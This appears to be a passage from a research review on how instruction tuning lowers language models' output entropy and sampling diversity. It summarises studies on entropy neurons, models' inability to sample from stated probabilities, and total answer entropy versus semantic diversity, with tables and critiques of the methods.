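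This goes further than the evidence allows. A neuron's effect depends on its activity as well as its weights, and its activity depends on earlier layers, so post-training could change how often the same neurons become active without changing their weights. The selection may also have missed relevant neurons, because entropy neurons don't always have large output weights. Du and colleagues' result rules out a large change in which neurons fit the definition, but not a change in what those neurons do. One could test for such a change by replacing the neurons' activity in the tuned model with their activity in the base model and measuring the change in entropy.

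### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Jang and colleagues tested whether models can produce random answers with given probabilities. When they asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls.

The error here is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for distributions with no overlap, so always choosing A when the target is 70% A gives an error of 0.3. Across five targets, eight prompts that asked for one sample at a time had average errors between 0.43 and 0.52. Two prompts that asked GPT-4o to describe the whole distribution each had an average error of 0.03.

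A higher temperature can't fix this. For some targets, the logits of the top two answers differed by more than 14, which makes the top answer over a million times as probable as the next. The entropy over those two answers is below 0.0001 bits, whereas a 70/30 choice has 0.88 bits. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17.

Part of the contrast is less surprising because the prompt stated the target, so GPT-4o could describe it by copying. A test with real opinion surveys avoids this problem. On 100 questions, GPT-4o's descriptions of how the public had answered had an average error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it answered each question once for each of 100 imaginary respondents. In a smaller test, 57% of respondent-question pairs got the same answer in all 50 calls.

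Post-training makes the problem worse, though base models also failed on the harder targets. These are the average errors over another set of five targets:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Jang and colleagues then scaled the weight change from instruction tuning before adding it to the base model. As they increased the scale from 0 to 125%, Qwen2.5's error rose from 0.20 to 0.52, and the probability of its most likely answer also rose. More training doesn't always raise the error, since a version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further pretraining on code had an error of 0.17, slightly below the base model's. These results are good evidence that instruction tuning itself lowers entropy on these prompts. They fit the earlier finding that instruction-tuned models give wrong first tokens more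 probability than their base models do.

Jang and colleagues measured only outputs, including the model's descriptions of the distribution, so the study doesn't show that the right distribution is present in the hidden states when the model gives a single answer. The model may work out the distribution only when asked to describe it. A probe on the hidden states just before a single answer could test this.

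### Longer answers can have more entropy in total

Tuned models often write longer answers than base models, which complicates comparisons of entropy per token. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) therefore adds up the next-token entropies over a whole answer, including the uncertainty about when to stop. The paper calls the average of this sum Canopy Entropy and proves it equals the joint entropy of the answer's length and content.

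The comparison covered base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on four tasks, with 100 prompts per task and 100 answers per prompt. The results for Gemma 3 12B show why length matters. The per-token values below are calculated from the reported figures, and all entropies include only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

| Task | Nats per token, base | Nats per token, tuned | Total nats, base | Total nats, tuned |
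|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.52 | 0.15 | 487 | 57 |
| Coding | 0.96 | 0.04 | 492 | 16 |
| Sentence completion | 2.18 | 0.58 | 1,084 | 513 |
| Stories | 2.08 | 0.80 | 692 | 892 |

For stories, entropy per token fell by more than half, but total entropy rose by 29%. Dividing the total by the entropy per token shows that the average story grew from about 330 to 1,120 tokens. Both measures fell on the other three tasks, so length doesn't explain the general drop in entropy.

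Tuning also changed which answers were uncertain. In most base models, longer answers to the same prompt had lower entropy per token. Tuning raised the correlation between length and entropy per token in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task, for example from −0.41 to 0.61 for Qwen3 8B on coding.

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether higher entropy goes with larger differences in meaning. They used a separate model to turn each answer into a vector and measured the average distance between the vectors for answers to the same prompt. After controlling for task, model family and length, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in entropy per token raised the log-odds of their diversity measure by 0.69 in base models and 2.01 in tuned ones. They conclude that tuned models convert uncertainty into differences in meaning more efficiently. This would make sense if tuning mainly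 removed uncertainty about wording, so that a larger share of the remaining entropy came from differences in meaning.

The slope could also be steeper for tuned models because they mostly have low entropy, while base models mostly have high entropy. If variety in meaning rises quickly with entropy at first and then levels off, tuned models will have a steeper slope even if both kinds follow the same curve. The result held with other embedding models and regression formulas, but comparing base and tuned models at the same entropy would be more convincing. The vectors came from a separate embedding model, so the study also doesn't show whether the tuned models' own hidden states distinguish these meanings more clearly.
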